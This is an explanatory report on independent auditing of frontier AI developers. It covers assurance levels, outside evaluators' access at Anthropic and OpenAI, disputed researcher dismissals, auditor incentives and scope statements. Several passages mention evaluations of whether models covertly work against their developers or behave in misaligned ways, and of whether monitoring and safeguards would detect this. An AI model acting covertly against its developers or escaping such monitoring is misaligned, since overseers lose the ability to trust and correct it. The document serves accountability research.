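The auditor should give an opinion on each important risk and identify the weakness that limits that opinion. A critical finding rules out a clean opinion on the company as a whole until a re-test shows that the company has fixed the problem.

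### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants and other professional auditors use two standard levels of assurance. **Reasonable assurance** is high but not absolute. The auditor tests enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the company reviewed flagged conversations as its rule requires, in all material respects." **Limited assurance** involves less work, mostly questioning staff and comparing figures. The auditor states the conclusion in negative form, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company did not follow its rule."

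Readers can easily mistake the negative form for confirmation that nothing is wrong. At the ransomware company, an auditor who interviewed the manager and read the signed weekly reports might honestly have written that nothing had come to their attention. If they had also checked the log, they would have found a problem and could not have written that.

At an AI developer, it matters how far the conclusion depends on the company's honesty, and neither level fully shows this. An auditor could check every entry in a log and still be wrong if the company had deleted some entries beforehand. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with the auditor taking less on trust at higher levels.

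| Level | Access and evidence | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller view of risks across the company | The recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
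| AAL-3 | Deeper access across the company's relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access can include model internals, training processes, records of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read very sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

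### The access that outsiders have now

Until recently, few outsiders had enough access to conduct even an AAL-1 audit. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, but Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users in December 2025. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers provided their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. They also approved which non-public details METR could disclose.

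On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

Anthropic has started to give a team from METR this kind of access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require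 narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the embedded team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

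These terms don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier will allow publication without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can challenge. METR's terms were also negotiated. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and Anthropic had recently become more open.

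### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dash in the table means those quotations give no answer.

| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Staff interviews | Redaction and publication |
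|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader test of monitoring awaits agreement | — | — | Findings, after redaction |
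| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers approved by OpenAI | One report, after redaction, without results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals, to monitor and debug training | — | — | Findings as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

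Under these terms, OpenAI can decide both whether to confirm an employee's claim and whether to provide the records that would prove it.

Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring it disputes over access, so at least one body with authority over OpenAI will see evidence that the public can't. Transluce isn't accepting payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

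### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about a manager would have good reason to stay silent. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

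thezvi raises a more basic problem, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may produce valuable research on models and monitoring, but none is a compliance audit.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

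Short pilots are a sensible way to begin, and OpenAI chose capable assessors without being forced to. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI gave METR narrower access than Anthropic had a month earlier, when there were no standards either. In October, METR had also published a proposal for assessing models' alignment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's agreed scope is narrower than that proposal.

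### The dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on staff interviews drew more attention because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October and said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures."

The researchers gave a different account a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he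 was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) cites the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising them.

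The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, and both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule, and managers might have treated them more harshly because of their warnings. An auditor would ask for the investigation file, the policy in force when the researchers shared the information, and records of how the company treated other employees who broke the same policy.

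Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees may now be afraid to talk to outsiders. An assessor who hears few complaints at OpenAI this winter should not take that as evidence that staff have few concerns. One remedy is a written rule on what employees may share with assessors, with protection for anyone who follows it.

### How auditors fail

**Payment.** An auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. However, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five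 years in building capacity for this kind of work. Accenture may be reluctant to offend an early client when it is investing so much in a new line of business.

METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do its work.

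**Shopping for a lenient auditor.** The ransomware company might describe the late reviews to three auditors and hire the one who would call them minor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers to prevent this. The board's audit committee could also choose the auditor and record every firm it approached, including those that declined.

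An auditor who checks only that the company has a 24-hour review rule is box-ticking, because the company may have the rule without anyone following it. A second auditor can check whether the working papers give, for each test, the result that would have counted as a failure. If they don't, the first auditor recorded that a document existed instead of testing the control. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own measures rather than just confirm the methods a company has chosen.

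**Reliance on AI tools.** The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far too many records to read themselves. Mother Jones reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

An auditor can measure part of this weakness. Suppose an AI tool reads a million transcripts, and people confirm that 300 of those it flags show serious misbehaviour. The auditor also mixed in 60 transcripts with known misbehaviour, and the tool flagged 45 of them, or 75%. If the tool catches real cases at the same rate, there are about 400 (300 ÷ 0.75), and it missed about 100. The true number could be higher, because the auditor could plant only kinds of misbehaviour that people already recognise.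 An auditor should also avoid relying solely on a model from the company under audit, because that model might share the weaknesses of the models it is checking.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He works for a security company, but his point is hard to dispute, since six people can't read everything a whole company of researchers and their AI agents write. METR also works with OpenAI, Google and Meta, so if its methods miss something, several developers' assessments may miss it too. Consortia would bring in other specialists, but only if developers don't all end up with the same few people.

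### Scholl's warning from the credit-rating agencies

Some of these problems might disappear if governments licensed auditors and if developers had to compete for good ratings, but Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks such a market would reward leniency. He is responding to proposals for governments to set safety standards and license private organisations to certify developers, who would receive partial protection from liability in return.

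His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans and paid the agencies to rate the packages. If an analyst refused to give a package the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. A strict agency would lose business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings would come years later and never threaten a lenient agency's survival. The agencies followed their incentives, and many ratings did not match the risks.

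Scholl thinks AI auditing could be worse than fire inspection in one respect. People who buy buildings usually want strict inspections, but some buyers of AI might welcome a lenient auditor because much of the harm would fall on other people.

Governments could license auditors, but Scholl points out that the government had certified the rating agencies too. A licence is more useful if someone inspects the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government and the power to withdraw accreditation. If it repeated a sample of audits every year, a lenient auditor could lose its licence before a disaster instead of after one. But regulators may not dare to close an auditor when there are only a few. Scholl says governments have already protected large accounting firms for that reason.

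Rotation makes a company change auditors every few years so that the two don't become too close, but the company can still choose another lenient auditor. Random assignment prevents that, since an auditor can't win a client by promising an easy result. Scholl objects that random assignment would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve audit methods. That objection is weaker if auditors compete on quality instead of for clients. The overseer could arrange this by assigning more audits to firms whose findings held up when it repeated their work.

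Public reporting would let outsiders compare an auditor's opinions with later incidents. This comparison works best for frequent, visible failures. Because catastrophes are rare, a lenient auditor could have a clean record until the first one happens.

Liability would make auditors pay for careless work, but only up to what they own. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million for a lenient opinion that adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but an auditor with $50 million in assets has an expected loss of at most $500,000, a tenth of the fee. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers charged careless auditors more.

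Assigning auditors at random and repeating the audits is the best answer to Scholl's argument, because it removes both the reward for leniency and the long wait for a penalty, whereas a licence alone removes neither. In voluntary assessments the developer still chooses the auditor, so Scholl's warning applies even when the auditor is unpaid.

### Stating what nobody examined

A reader can judge an opinion only if the auditor says where the evidence stops. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its Anthropic report will openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. A phrase such as "subject to the usual limitations" isn't enough. The auditor should list what they asked for, what the company refused, its reason, and how the refusal affects the conclusion. The ransomware company's auditor might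 write:

> On 3 November the company refused, citing security, to let us examine versions of the model that only staff use, so we give no opinion on internal use. The company chose nine of the 12 employees we interviewed. It also removed two paragraphs about weaknesses in the filter, so readers can't see all the evidence for our opinion on the filter.

This statement belongs next to the opinion, since many people read only the first page. METR put its note on independence at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. In the opening summary of its Hugging Face report, METR (2026) stated whether OpenAI had redacted important information that the two could not agree how to describe. It also disclosed that it had changed emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, and that checking OpenAI's separate report was outside its scope.

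If the missing evidence could reverse the conclusion, a note about the gap is not enough, and the auditor should decline to give an opinion on that risk. Accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion. It differs from an adverse opinion, which an auditor gives when there is enough evidence to say that the company failed.

A reader can check a scope statement against the company's safety framework. The statement should list each risk in the framework as either examined or left out. If a risk isn't listed, the reader should ask the auditor about it and treat it as unexamined until the auditor answers.
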